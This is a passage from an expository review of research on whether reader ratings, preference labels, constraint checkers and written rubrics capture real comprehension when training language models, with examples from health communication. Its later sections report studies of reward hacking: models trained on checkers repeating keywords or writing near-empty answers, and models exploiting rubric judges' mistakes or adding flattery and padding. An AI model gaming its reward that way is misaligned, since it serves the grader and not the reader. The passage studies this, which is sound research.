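Some of the answers were careless. In about half of the responses from people who called themselves experts on the topic, every answer was wrong. Guo and colleagues therefore ran an additional analysis on only 459 of the 1,346 complete responses, those from people who passed an attention check and took a typical amount of time. The comparison between versions used all 1,346, so noise may have hidden a real difference in the ratings. The paper also doesn't specify which text Llama 3 used to write the questions. If Llama 3 used the human-written summary, the questions would have favoured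 readers of that version.

### How well a rating predicts a test score

In the stricter subset, Guo and colleagues estimated how test scores changed with each rating and each of ten automatic metrics, allowing for differences between readers and between abstracts. The table shows the change in correct answers, in percentage points, when a measure was one standard deviation higher.

| Measure | Change in correct answers | 95% interval |
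|---|---|---|
| Reader's rating: faithfulness | +4.8 | +1.6 to +7.9 |
| Reader's rating: background | +4.5 | +1.3 to +7.8 |
| Reader's rating: coherence | +4.0 | +0.9 to +7.1 |
| Reader's rating: informativeness | +3.9 | +0.7 to +7.2 |
| Reader's rating: simplicity | +3.7 | +0.4 to +7.1 |
| QAEval | +3.9 | +1.3 to +6.5 |
| BERTScore | +1.1 | −1.5 to +3.7 |
| LENS | +0.6 | −2.0 to +3.3 |
| ROUGE | −0.1 | −2.7 to +2.5 |

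Ratings do carry some information about comprehension, but not much. The published counts imply that individual test scores had a standard deviation of about 34 percentage points, so the correlation between a rating and a score was only about 0.11 to 0.14. If ratings and scores both followed a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the response with the higher rating would also have the higher test score with probability

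1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π

which is 53 to 55 per cent, barely better than a coin toss. This understates the link with real understanding, because a test of three questions is itself a noisy measure. On the other hand, these ratings came from the people who took the test. A rater who is not the reader would probably predict the reader's score less well.

The result for background suggests one reason why simple wording may not be enough. Lay readers often need a definition, an example or context that the original abstract leaves out because specialists already know it. For instance, the patient's answer about high blood pressure advises taking the tablet "even when you feel fine", which makes more sense after the explanation that damage builds up over years. However, the evidence is only a correlation, because Guo and colleagues did not add or remove background. Readers who understood a summary may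 have been more inclined to call its background sufficient.

LENS is the automatic metric most similar to a reward model, because its developers trained it on human preferences between simplified texts. It did not predict comprehension in the subset or in the full data. QAEval, which turns a reference text into questions and answers and then checks whether a language model can find the answers in the summary, predicted comprehension in both. Several other metrics, including BERTScore, also predicted comprehension in the full data, so the evidence against them is less clear than the table suggests.

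### Simplified text against the original

*LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues at Google, 2025) reports a much larger test. The researchers randomly assigned 4,563 people to read difficult texts in their original form, as simplified by Gemini 1.5 Flash, or both. The 31 short texts covered six subject areas, and each had two multiple-choice questions that the researchers wrote without seeing the simplified versions. They excluded anyone with an educational background in a subject from reading its texts, so the readers were close to the intended audience.

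Readers of the original texts answered 44.3 per cent of questions correctly, and readers of the simplified texts 48.2 per cent, a gain of 3.9 points (95 per cent interval 1.6 to 6.3). With five options per question, guessing would give 20 per cent. Perceived ease rose by 0.33 on a five-point scale and confidence by 0.24. Scores were lower when people could not look back at the text, but the gain from simplification was about the same.

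| Subject | Change in correct answers | Significant rise in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers | +14.6 points | Yes |
| Finance | +5.5 points | Yes |
| Aerospace and computing | +3.8 points | No |
| Law | +3.5 points | Yes |
| Biology articles and news | No gain reported | Yes |
| Literature and philosophy | No gain reported | Yes |

Simplification helped most with biomedical papers, which had many of the hardest questions. One passage on a lung disease originally stated that "gas exchange is impaired". The rewrite explained emphysema and fibrosis in passing and ended by stating that the lungs "cannot exchange gases properly". The share of correct answers to the question about this passage rose by 38 percentage points.

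In biology and literature, people felt more confident after reading the simplified text, but Guidroz and colleagues did not report a gain in accuracy. They conclude that greater confidence is a poor proxy for comprehension. If those readers had supplied preference labels, they might well have marked the simplified version as better.

The researchers had not optimised their system for comprehension either. One Gemini model rated each rewrite's readability, using a prompt they had refined against human judgements of 129 pairs of texts. Another checked for missing, invented or distorted claims. An automatic loop then revised the simplification prompt 824 times to maximise the readability score after a deduction for errors. So readability ratings, combined with a check on content, can be a useful target when the original text is very hard for its readers.

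### What the machine's text is compared with

The two studies can both be right, because they compare machine-written text with different things. Suppose that readers get 44 per cent of questions right from an expert's text, 48 per cent from a machine's simplification and 55 per cent from a summary that a person wrote for the public. Google's comparison with the expert's text would show a gain of 4 points, and Guo's comparison with the human summary would show a deficit of 7. Guo and colleagues did not test anyone on the abstract alone, so their results don't show that GPT-4's summaries were worse than the originals.

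Readers sometimes understand a model's text better than a professional's. *Translating Legalese* (Ash, Kesari and colleagues, 2024) reports a July 2023 experiment in which 120 Americans read summaries of US Supreme Court decisions. Legal professionals wrote some of the summaries, and the others were by GPT-4, which was told to write for seventh-graders (aged about twelve) and define legal terms. About 80 per cent of GPT-4's readers correctly identified which way the court had ruled, compared with roughly 70 per cent of the professionals' readers. Readers also rated GPT-4's summaries as clearer, and this advantage was larger among people without a college education.

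Ratings and test scores agreed here, probably because the texts differed so much. The professionals' summaries scored 30 on Flesch Reading Ease, a level suitable for university graduates, and GPT-4's scored 65. In Guo's study, both kinds of summary were already meant for lay readers. The size of the difference matters for preference data because reward models often choose between several answers that are all fairly good. Readers' impressions may be reliable enough to reject an answer full of unexplained jargon, but not to pick the most informative of eight plain ones.

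Agreement on easy cases can also make labels look better than they are. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers with scientific backgrounds compared original summaries with simplified ones, and chose the simplified version for understanding in 73 of 92 judgements. Developers train reward models on pairwise choices like these. But replacing terms such as "latent variables" and "NP-hard" with general phrases also made some summaries less precise, and we can't tell from a vote for the easier text whether the reader noticed.

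### Readers who know the topic

How much a reader benefits from a text also depends on what they already know. *Know Your Audience* (August, Lo and colleagues, 2024) tested this with ten scientific papers that had been popular on Reddit. In the first of three studies, a science writer summarized each paper once for high-school students and once for college-educated adults. A third summary used sentences from the paper itself. Each of 199 online workers read one summary at each of the three levels and rated how easy and interesting it was and how familiar they were with the topic.

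People who had never heard of a topic rated the simplest summary 1.49 points easier to read than the paper's own sentences, on a five-point scale. They were also 1.16 points more confident that they had understood it. People who knew the topic well gave all three versions similar ratings.

However, the most familiar readers skipped more of the simplest version. Of the five sections that readers had to click to open, they left an average of 0.68 more closed than in the most complex version. In a second study, where GPT-3 wrote the simpler versions, the difference was 0.90 sections. People skipped the section on limitations most often. These readers could therefore learn less from a summary even if they rated it as highly as the others.

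Readers this familiar with a topic gave only 26 of the 597 familiarity ratings in the first study. In the second, 54 of 573 ratings came from people who said they had written research papers on the topic, which is hard to believe of online workers reading about ten unrelated papers.

Simpler summaries also usually leave things out. The science writer's simplest version kept about 48 per cent of the facts in the original sentences, and GPT-3's kept 42 per cent. In a third study, August and colleagues had GPT-3.5 explain details instead of removing them. The simplest version then kept 98 per cent of the facts but averaged 1,005 words, twice as long as the original. Only people new to the topic found it significantly easier to read, by 0.36 points. August and colleagues report that readers familiar with the topic skipped more of the simpler summaries in all three studies, but in the third the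 effect appeared only for the middle version, among moderately familiar readers.

An average over all these readers would not show who benefits. In the first study, 60 per cent of the familiarity ratings were at the lowest level. If these newcomers gained 1.49 points from the simplest text and everyone else gained nothing, the average gain would be 0.9 points. In a sample with only 10 per cent newcomers, it would be 0.15. The simplest text would have the highest average in both samples, although most people in the second would gain nothing from it and some might skip the limitations. Familiar readers who find all versions equally easy would also choose almost at random in preference pairs. Newcomers would then determine which response the reward model scores higher, and the labels would not show the disadvantage to familiar readers.

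The study by August and colleagues is good evidence that readers' preferences vary with familiarity. It is only indirect evidence about comprehension, because the researchers asked readers how confident they were in their understanding but did not test them.

### Studies that ask patients whether they understood

Much of the evidence on AI-simplified health information also measures only how well people think they understand it. In *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, Alabed, Anderson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in which language models rewrote the results of scans and X-rays. Where the same people rated both versions, the rewritten reports scored 2.00 points higher for understandability on a five-point scale, a large difference. But the studies measured only perceived understanding. Alabed and colleagues warn that this doesn't always match actual understanding,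 and call for objective tests.

*Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations* (Seo, Yook and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 1,000 people in total, that also relied on self-report. Participants either had insomnia symptoms or smoked, and they read about software designed to treat their problem. They rated their own understanding from 0 to 4 before and after reading.

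| Experiment | Text | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insomnia | Manufacturer's original | 1.34 | 1.38 |
| Insomnia | GPT-4o's version | 1.29 | 1.61 |
| Nicotine dependence | Manufacturer's original | 1.32 | 1.35 |
| Nicotine dependence | GPT-4o's version | 1.30 | 1.55 |

People thought they had learned more from GPT-4o's versions, though they still rated their understanding below the scale's midpoint. Formatting may explain part of the effect, since GPT-4o's versions had clearer paragraphs and emphasised the key points, while the originals appeared as plain text. Reward models often favour such formatting too, so a model trained on these ratings could learn to reward layout as much as explanation.

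A newer trial found only a small gain in tested understanding. Alarifi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, gave 803 online workers either a radiologist's report of a brain scan or a version simplified by ChatGPT 5.2. The average score on a seven-question quiz was 5.61 with the original and 5.78 with the simplified report, a gain of about 2 percentage points that was statistically significant but small (Cohen's d of about 0.12). More than 80 per cent of participants had a degree, and those who read the original already answered 80 per cent of questions correctly, which left little room for improvement. The study used a single report, so others might show a larger gain.

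Other studies have found larger objective gains in comprehension. In *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*, patients gave ChatGPT's versions of five kinds of medical document higher ratings and answered more questions correctly. *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* reports median comprehension scores of 4 for GPT-4's letter and 2 for a conventional one among 341 adults. Among 791 medical and nursing students, the medians were 4 and 3. The researchers assigned people by whether their age was odd or even, which is not proper randomisation but is unlikely to have biased the result much.

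These trials suggest that simplifying a clinical document usually helps, but self-reports can't establish by how much. All the trials compared simplified texts with technical originals, which were usually clinical documents but were the manufacturers' own patient materials in the insomnia and nicotine experiments. If simplification is an improvement on average, a reward model needs to learn which of two simplified texts works better, and the trials provide no evidence on that.

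### Texts that feel easy

Long before chatbots, researchers distinguished how difficult a text seems from how difficult it is to understand. In *User Evaluation of the Effects of a Text Simplification Algorithm*, Leroy, Endicott and colleagues (2013) set out to reduce both kinds of difficulty with a tool that replaces unfamiliar terms. Later experiments show that one can change without the other.

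In *Evaluation of an online text simplification editor using manual and automated metrics*, readers rated simplified texts 0.27 points easier than the originals on a four-point scale. On the five true-or-false questions asked after reading, readers of the simplified text did significantly better on only one, with 78 per cent correct against 52. But they had the same 26-point lead on that question before reading, so the text can't explain the difference. Simplification may have helped with at least one multiple-choice question, where correct answers rose from 37 to 57 per cent.

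People can understand information better or worse than they feel they do. *Parallel Corpus Analysis of Text and Audio Comprehension* compared health information presented as text with the same information as audio.

| Source | Perceived difficulty | Correct answers: text | Correct answers: audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay summaries from the *BMJ* | Text significantly easier | 72% | 69% |
| WebMD, a health website | No significant difference | 75% | 55% |

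For the lay summaries, people noticed a clear difference in difficulty, but it hardly affected their answers. For WebMD, they noticed little difference but scored 20 points lower with audio. A rater who compared the two WebMD versions by how hard they felt would have missed this drop, which was the larger effect.

### Readers with less education or limited English

People with low health literacy have the most to gain from an answer that suits them, but few AI studies focus on them. The commentary *Why We Need Patients and Community at the Center* notes that research on AI for patient communication has mostly examined accuracy and safety, and has rarely evaluated health literacy.

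The closest recent trial with an objective test of understanding did not involve AI. In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (2026), Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues tested three consent forms for the same stroke study. They recruited 334 American adults, oversampling people who had not finished high school, and asked them 14 questions once they could no longer see the form.

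| Form | Words | Flesch-Kincaid grade | Correct answers | Felt well informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7,080 | 10.7 | 65.7% | 93.2% |
| Medium | 3,941 | 6.0 | 79.3% | 96.2% |
| Short | 1,376 | 5.3 | 69.3% | 95.9% |

People understood the medium form best, yet nearly everyone felt well informed whichever form they read. Choosing by reading grade would also have favoured the short form, which people didn't understand significantly better than the original. The medium form used tables and timelines as well as plainer words, so the trial can't show which change helped. Emanuel and colleagues also report no gain in comprehension among less educated participants. A reward model trained on average test scores could therefore still give high rewards to texts that do little for the readers who struggle most.

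Some readers need more than a better-worded text. *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent* describes a 2025 trial in which people with limited English read a translated booklet about treatment for myeloma, a blood cancer. Two questions tested whether they understood that the treatment aims to control the disease and can't cure it completely. Only 19 of 121 people answered both correctly: 10 of 61 with a machine translation and 9 of 60 with a professional one. Raters who compared only how well the translations read would not have learned that about five in six readers missed the main point with either one.

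### Wrong labels and more data

Preference labels can misrepresent comprehension in two ways. Raters may differ at random because some are tired or careless. With enough pairs, this noise shrinks the gap between two scores but doesn't change which is higher. Raters may also share a mistaken impression, such as that they are well informed. In that case, more labels only reinforce the wrong order in the reward model.

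Suppose 80 per cent of patients know what to do about a missed dose after reading a plain, slightly dull answer, but only 60 per cent do after reading a warm, flowing one. If 65 per cent of raters prefer the warm answer, the reward model will learn to score it higher, and best-of-N will choose it every time. The training data would not reveal the problem, and a test set of more preference pairs would count the reward model's choice as correct.

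Raters who aren't the intended readers can all make the same mistake. A physician may not notice that an answer for patients leaves "diuretic" unexplained, because physicians already know the word. If the prompt states the intended reader, raters know whose understanding to judge, but they still have to guess what that person would understand. Testing what some of the intended readers understand would show how accurate those guesses are.

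### Comprehension as a training signal

Guo and colleagues propose that reinforcement learning should reward comprehension instead of readability alone. They did not train a model this way, but a developer could adapt their design to collect the labels. Separate groups of readers would each see one response and answer the same questions, and the response whose readers did better would be labeled as chosen. One person can't test both responses fairly, because they would learn some of the answers from the first before reading the second.

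The cost would depend on how much the responses differ. Suppose each response gets 100 independent answers from readers. If the true difference is 3.9 percentage points, the average gain in Google's trial, the better response would score higher only about 71 per cent of the time. With the 14.6 points found for biomedical papers, it would score higher about 98 per cent of the time. An ordinary preference label needs one rater, so a developer could probably afford comprehension labels for only a small share of the pairs. They might be most useful for checking whether a reward model trained on cheap preference labels ranks responses in the same order as readers' test scores.

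The questions would also have to suit the reader. Physicians may already know the answers, in which case they would score near 100 per cent with either response and the test would not distinguish the two responses. Measuring how quickly physicians find the drug they need might work better.

A language model could take the test in place of the reader to reduce the cost. QAEval does something similar, and in Guo's data it predicted people's test scores about as well as their own ratings of simplicity did. Qiu and colleagues' test with GPT-4o-mini worked similarly. But a language model can find facts in prose that is too difficult for a patient. If such a test were the only reward, a chatbot could earn full marks by packing every tested fact into one dense paragraph. Google's loop reduced this risk by scoring readability and content together, but its effect on comprehension was known only after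 people took the test.

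## Training on constraint checkers and written rubrics

Testing readers on every response is too expensive, but developers don't have to rely on a single learned score either. The main alternative is to split a request into separate requirements, grade each one, and train the language model on the weighted result:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each c is 1 if the response meets the corresponding requirement and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is a weight. A program can check a word limit, but for most other requirements an LLM judge has to work from a written checklist or rubric.

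For the patient's request about high blood pressure, a developer might write the requirements "is under 100 words" (weight 1), "says what to do on days when the patient feels well" (weight 2) and "uses no unexplained medical terms" (weight 2). The plain answer A scores 1.0 and the technical answer B scores 0.2. For a physician, the last two requirements could become "names the first-line drug classes" and "says when to look for secondary causes". A would then score 0.2 and B would score 1.0. The developer can reverse the preference by changing the written requirements, without any reversed training pairs.

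### What checking programs can teach

In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) tested how much a language model can learn from checking programs alone, and whether it can then follow new kinds of constraint. The older IFEval benchmark has only 25 kinds of checkable instruction, and by 2025 many models scored above 80 per cent on it. The researchers wrote 58 new kinds for IFBench, the source of RewardBench 2's constraints. (Peng and colleagues have published a different benchmark also called IFBench.) GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50 per cent on the new constraints, which suggests that models had learned IFEval's constraints better than the general skill of following constraints.

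For training, Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 29 constraints that don't overlap with IFBench's 58, and also used IFEval's. The language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and programs checked them against the constraints. The GRPO algorithm then raised the probability of responses that scored above the average for their prompt. Tülu 3 8B, an open chat model, rose from 81.1 to 92.2 per cent on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 per cent on IFBench, whose constraints it had never trained on.

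Variety in the training data helped. Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints worked better than training on prompts with fewer, even though no test combined more than three. The model did worse when the numbers in its training constraints came from outside the tested range, for example limits of 20 to 40 sentences when the test used 1 to 20. Training on a wider range that included the tested one worked at least as well as training on the tested range alone.

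The same programs can label preference pairs, so the researchers could compare the two training methods on identical prompts. In each pair, the chosen response met every constraint and the rejected response broke at least one. The table shows IFEval scores in per cent.

| Starting model | Before | After training on pairs (DPO) | After direct reward (GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu trained only by imitation | 72.8 | 76.9 | 85.8 |
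| Tülu already trained on ordinary preference pairs | 81.1 | 79.7 | 89.7 |

Pairs helped the first model much less than the direct reward did, and slightly harmed the second. On IFBench the direct reward was ahead by only 1.3 to 3.4 points. Pairs probably did worse partly because each pair needs a response that meets every constraint. The five models that wrote the responses managed this on only 6 to 26 per cent of prompts, mostly easy ones. Of the fully correct cases, 54 per cent had a single constraint and 2 per cent had five. With a direct reward, the model can get credit for meeting three of five constraints.

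### Obeying the constraint at the task's expense

A constraint checker rewards a response for meeting the constraints even when the response is useless. One of Pyatkin and colleagues' prompts asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and required at least 972 words, several keywords and six highlighted passages. The trained model kept repeating the highlighted keywords and never solved the problem. More generally, GPT-4.1 rated the model's answers to the underlying requests lower after training than before.

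The researchers suggest bringing a reward model back in. If V is the checkers' reward and S is the reward model's score, the new reward is

- V + 1 if V is above 0 and S is above 7
- V − 0.5 if V is above 0 and S is 7 or lower
- V if V is 0 or lower

The threshold of 7 is roughly the reward model's average score. A response that meets none of the constraints gains nothing from being fluent, and one that meets them must still be reasonably good to earn the full reward. AlpacaEval 2, in the table, uses an LLM judge to grade general chat quality.

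| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before checker training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Checker reward only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Checker reward plus reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The combination restored most of the lost chat quality but lost about three-quarters of the gain on IFBench. Part of that trade-off may be unavoidable because some constraints make an answer worse. The reward model may also have scored good answers lower for obeying an odd constraint, since most reward models of that period gave constraints little weight. The combined run lasted only 1,100 steps, so longer training might have narrowed the gap.

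### Putting the task into the reward

In *LIFT* (unrelated to Yuan and colleagues' method of that name for teaching word limits), Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (October 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on Pyatkin and colleagues' training set with the checkers as the only reward. The median answer to held-out prompts shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps and to 18 after 390. By then, 38 per cent of all answers had fewer than 30 words and scored at least 0.8 out of 1. Some of these contained little more than the required words, and others were empty headings or a phrase repeated many times.

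Each prompt in LIFT-Train, the researchers' own training set, is a request for a document on a given topic, usually with an outline, and with requirements for individual sections. Programs check some of these requirements, such as the language or how often a word appears. An LLM judge checks the others, most of which are about what the section must cover. A model that follows every formatting rule without writing the document therefore gets almost no reward. When Goldstein and colleagues trained the same model on this set, its median answer length stayed between 389 and 534 words, and no answer of fewer than 30 words scored 0.8 or more.

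Neither kind of training had much effect on AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, two judge-scored benchmarks that neither training set is modeled on. Checker-only training lowered scores by 1.8 and 0.8 points respectively, and LIFT-Train raised them by 0.9 and 0.3, but changes this small could be noise. Checker-only training helped far more on IFBench, where it added 16 points and LIFT-Train added less than one.

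Goldstein and colleagues call a constraint "scoped" if it applies to one section, as in "write section 2.1 in French", rather than to the whole response. Scoping doesn't seem to explain why the answers stayed long, because they also stayed long when the researchers trained on a version without outlines, in which every constraint applied to the whole response. The researchers attribute the length to the content requirements, which that version kept. The comparison is imperfect because the prompts still covered different topics from those in the checker-only set.

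Scoping mainly makes grading more accurate. People labelled 305 pairs of a constraint and a response, and found that the response broke the constraint in 78 of them. Gemma-4-31B, the judge used in training, detected only 10 of these violations when it was given the full prompt and the full response. It detected 33 when it was given only the passage that the constraint governed, so it still missed more than half.

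Language models also follow scoped constraints more easily. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 on the scoped tasks and 0.71 on those where every constraint covered the whole response, and the gap remained when the researchers compared tasks with similar numbers of constraints. In principle, scoping would also let one document serve two readers, with a plain summary for the patient and a technical section for the physician, each with its own requirements. LIFT's constraint types don't include a stated audience, so nobody has used it to test this.

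### Answers that obey a ban but leave things out

Even without checker training, models can lose content to obey a constraint. In *One Token Away from Collapse* (April 2026), Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues added one trivial rule at a time to 40 requests for explanations, advice and comparisons. The rules banned things like commas, colons, bullet points or the word "the". The models obeyed most of the rules more than 90 per cent of the time, but judges who saw the answers side by side rated the constrained ones much less comprehensive. The average loss in comprehensiveness ranged from 14 per cent for Mistral 7B to 48 per cent for Qwen 2.5 7B, depending partly on the judge. Llama 3.3 70B lost more than the smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

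Ten people with scientific training rated answers from three of the models without knowing which were constrained, and found losses of 17 to 47 per cent. In a smaller sample, the constrained answers kept only about half of the factual claims in the unconstrained ones. The models were mostly capable of better answers. Llama 3.1 8B kept 96 per cent of the original length when it answered freely and then rewrote its answer without the banned item, but 49 per cent when it had to obey the ban from the start. Base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions, showed no consistent loss.

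This matters for training because checkers and rubrics usually grade one response at a time. A program that checks for commas gives full marks to both the thorough answer and the thin one, and an LLM judge may also give them similar scores. When GPT-4o-mini scored Llama's answers separately, the average quality score fell by only 3.5 per cent, but when it compared them side by side, comprehensiveness fell by 23 per cent.

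The researchers also tried requests a business might make. Asking for plain language lowered comprehensiveness by 33 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and 50 per cent for Qwen 2.5 7B. Some of that drop is what the user asked for, since plain language rules out technical detail, and a newly diagnosed patient may be better off with fewer facts. But the loss from banning commas suggests that a model asked to write for a patient may also leave out facts the patient needs.

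### Rubrics written by physicians

For HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, physicians wrote down what a good answer needs, and an LLM judge checks each point. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians with experience across 60 countries helped develop HealthBench's 5,000 conversations.

HealthBench's conversations come from laypeople and health professionals, and each conversation has its own rubric. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes seven themes. One, expertise-tailored communication, tests whether a model adapts its wording and depth to a lay or professional user. Another tests whether the level of detail is right. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and a conversation's score is the points earned divided by the total positive points.

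In one HealthBench conversation, a clinician says that a patient with haemophilia is still bleeding and losing blood pressure. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the clinician to call for help in the first sentence or two, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for a specific dose of clotting factor. It subtracts 10 if the response never says to call for help. A response that mentions only fluids therefore scores 7 − 10 = −3 out of 25, or −0.12. HealthBench averages these scores over all conversations before clipping the result to between 0 and 1, according to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026).

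According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), physicians disagree in about 22.5 per cent of cases about whether a response meets a criterion, and neither their specialties nor the design of the rubrics explains much of this disagreement. The next table compares LLM judges with physicians using macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for met and unmet criteria.

| Judge | Judge against physicians | Physicians against one another |
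|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, the original judge | 0.709 | 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme |
| GPT-4.1, on 3,000 random examples | 0.707 | 0.681 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.698 | 0.672 |

The second row is an October 2026 replication from *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), and the third row is from *MeditronFO* (2026). An LLM judge thus agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with one another. However, the physicians' labels cover a small set of general criteria, and most of HealthBench's criteria are specific to one conversation. Agreement among physicians also does not show that patients would understand an answer.

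*Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's original HealthBench results, leading models did worst on health data tasks, such as interpreting clinical notes, rather than on tailoring answers to the user. On the 1,000 hardest conversations, Ravichandran and colleagues list total scores of 0.02 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.46 for GPT-5 and 0.42 for the later GPT-5.2. These totals combine all seven themes, so a model could improve its score without getting better at tailoring. *ClinConsensus* (2026) notes that HealthBench doesn't report how many of its conversations are with professionals and how many are with laypeople.

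The same paper describes the scoring as compensatory, which means that points for one criterion can make up for failing another. Suppose a rubric for answering a patient's question gives 8 points for saying to take the tablet every day, 7 for naming the organs at risk and 5 for using words that the patient would understand. A dense technical answer that covers both facts scores 15 out of 20. A plain answer that leaves out the organs scores 13, so the answer that the patient can't understand scores higher. The plain answer wins only if the wording criterion is worth more than 7 points. A rubric can therefore include a criterion about the reader but give it too few points to change which answer wins.

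### Checklists against reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared checklists and reward models as sources of training labels, using 130,000 requests from real chatbot users. Small models wrote answers of varying quality to each request, and a 72-billion-parameter model wrote a weighted list of ways an answer could fail. The large model then scored new answers on each item, with help from a program where one could check the item exactly.

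The researchers turned these scores into preference pairs and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them with DPO. For comparison, they had two dedicated reward models label pairs in the same way, and had the 72-billion-parameter judge label pairs without a checklist. The first three tests in the table measure how well a model follows instructions, and the last two measure general chat quality. The IFEval column shows the average of four published scores.

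| Source of the labels | IFEval | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork reward model, 27B | 76.4 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model, 8B | 76.0 | 70.4 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| LLM judge, one overall score | 75.2 | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| LLM judge with checklists | 78.6 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

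Only the checklists improved all five scores. Skywork's reward model did much better than the checklists on AlpacaEval, though correcting for length removes about half of its lead. The judge that used checklists was far larger than either reward model, which could explain some of its advantage over them, but not its advantage over the same judge without checklists.

On FollowBench's Situation constraints, some of which describe the user, training on the reward models' labels lowered the score from 78.1 to 74.7 or 71.8, depending on the reward model, while training on the checklists raised it to 80.0. Every checklist included a general item that covered, among other things, whether the response's tone and formality matched the context. The study doesn't isolate the effect of that item.

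All of these models learned from pairs, so the comparison is evidence that pairs can teach instruction-following if the labels reflect the instructions. It also shows that predicting preferences more accurately doesn't guarantee a better instruction-follower. On the "Chat Hard" part of the original RewardBench, Skywork's model picked the preferred answer 89.9 per cent of the time and checklist scores 80.7 per cent, yet the checklists produced the better instruction-follower. But checklists need more computation. Grading the answers took about four days on eight high-end graphics processors, while a reward model needs only one quick pass per answer.

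*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared rubrics in reinforcement learning with a judge's overall rating from 1 to 10, not with a dedicated reward model. The study used 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing. The resulting HealthBench scores, in per cent, are below.

| Reward during training | Score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall rating | 23.9 |
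| Judge's overall rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7 |
| Rubric that a language model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubric that a language model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9 |
| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8 |

When given a good reference answer, a language model wrote rubrics about as useful as the physicians'. In a separate experiment, rubrics written for each prompt worked better than one list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", applied to every prompt. An instruction to "suit the reader" would probably have the same weakness as the generic list if nobody specified the reader.

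HealthBench scores answers against rubrics, so it favours models trained on rubrics. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini graded the answers during both training and the test, so a model that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes could have scored higher on the test too.

### How rubrics fail

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that models do exploit such mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B checking its answers against the rubric. Three leading models from early 2026 then graded the same answers. On the medical questions, when GPT-4o-mini gave credit for criteria that had not earned credit before, all three leading models rejected 39 per cent of those credits early in training and 65 per cent by the end. With the stronger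 checker, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

The checkers made three kinds of mistake about equally often. They accepted an answer that met only part of a requirement, gave credit for things the answer only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the right one. For example, if a criterion asks for plain words and an explanation of every medical term, a checker making the first kind of mistake would pass a plainly worded answer that never explains "diuretic".

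Better checking doesn't help with what the rubric leaves out. On the medical questions, after training with the stronger checker, the three leading models preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the rubric, but the original model's answers for 78.4 per cent when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85. The judges were language models and may have biases of their own, but all three agreed on the direction of these changes.

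Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what rubrics give points for. In their data, 90.2 per cent of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6 per cent was for being correct or leaving something out. HealthBench is less lopsided, at 76.1 and 22.5 per cent. Rubric writers can list the facts an answer should contain much more easily than all the ways it could confuse someone. This is a serious weakness when the reader is a patient, because an answer can earn more points by adding drug classes and warnings until the one important instruction is hard to find. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports that HealthBench Professional, a later version, adjusts its scores for response length.

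Rubrics that a model writes for each prompt can also make a judge less accurate. On RewardBench 2, Yue and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's overall accuracy fell from 57.0 to 50.6 per cent when it first wrote its own rubrics. With rubrics from the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash, overall accuracy was back at 57.0 per cent, but accuracy on checkable constraints rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent and accuracy on safety fell from 69.6 to 53.4. The researchers attributed 34.2 per cent of the failures with self-written rubrics to missing criteria and 24.1 per cent to rigid or misdirected ones. The model wrote each rubric from the prompt alone, so the rubric couldn't account for how the responses would differ.

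Training on rubrics can also encourage flattery, self-praise and padding, according to *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Reward models share some of these weaknesses, so replacing a reward model with a rubric doesn't necessarily remove them.

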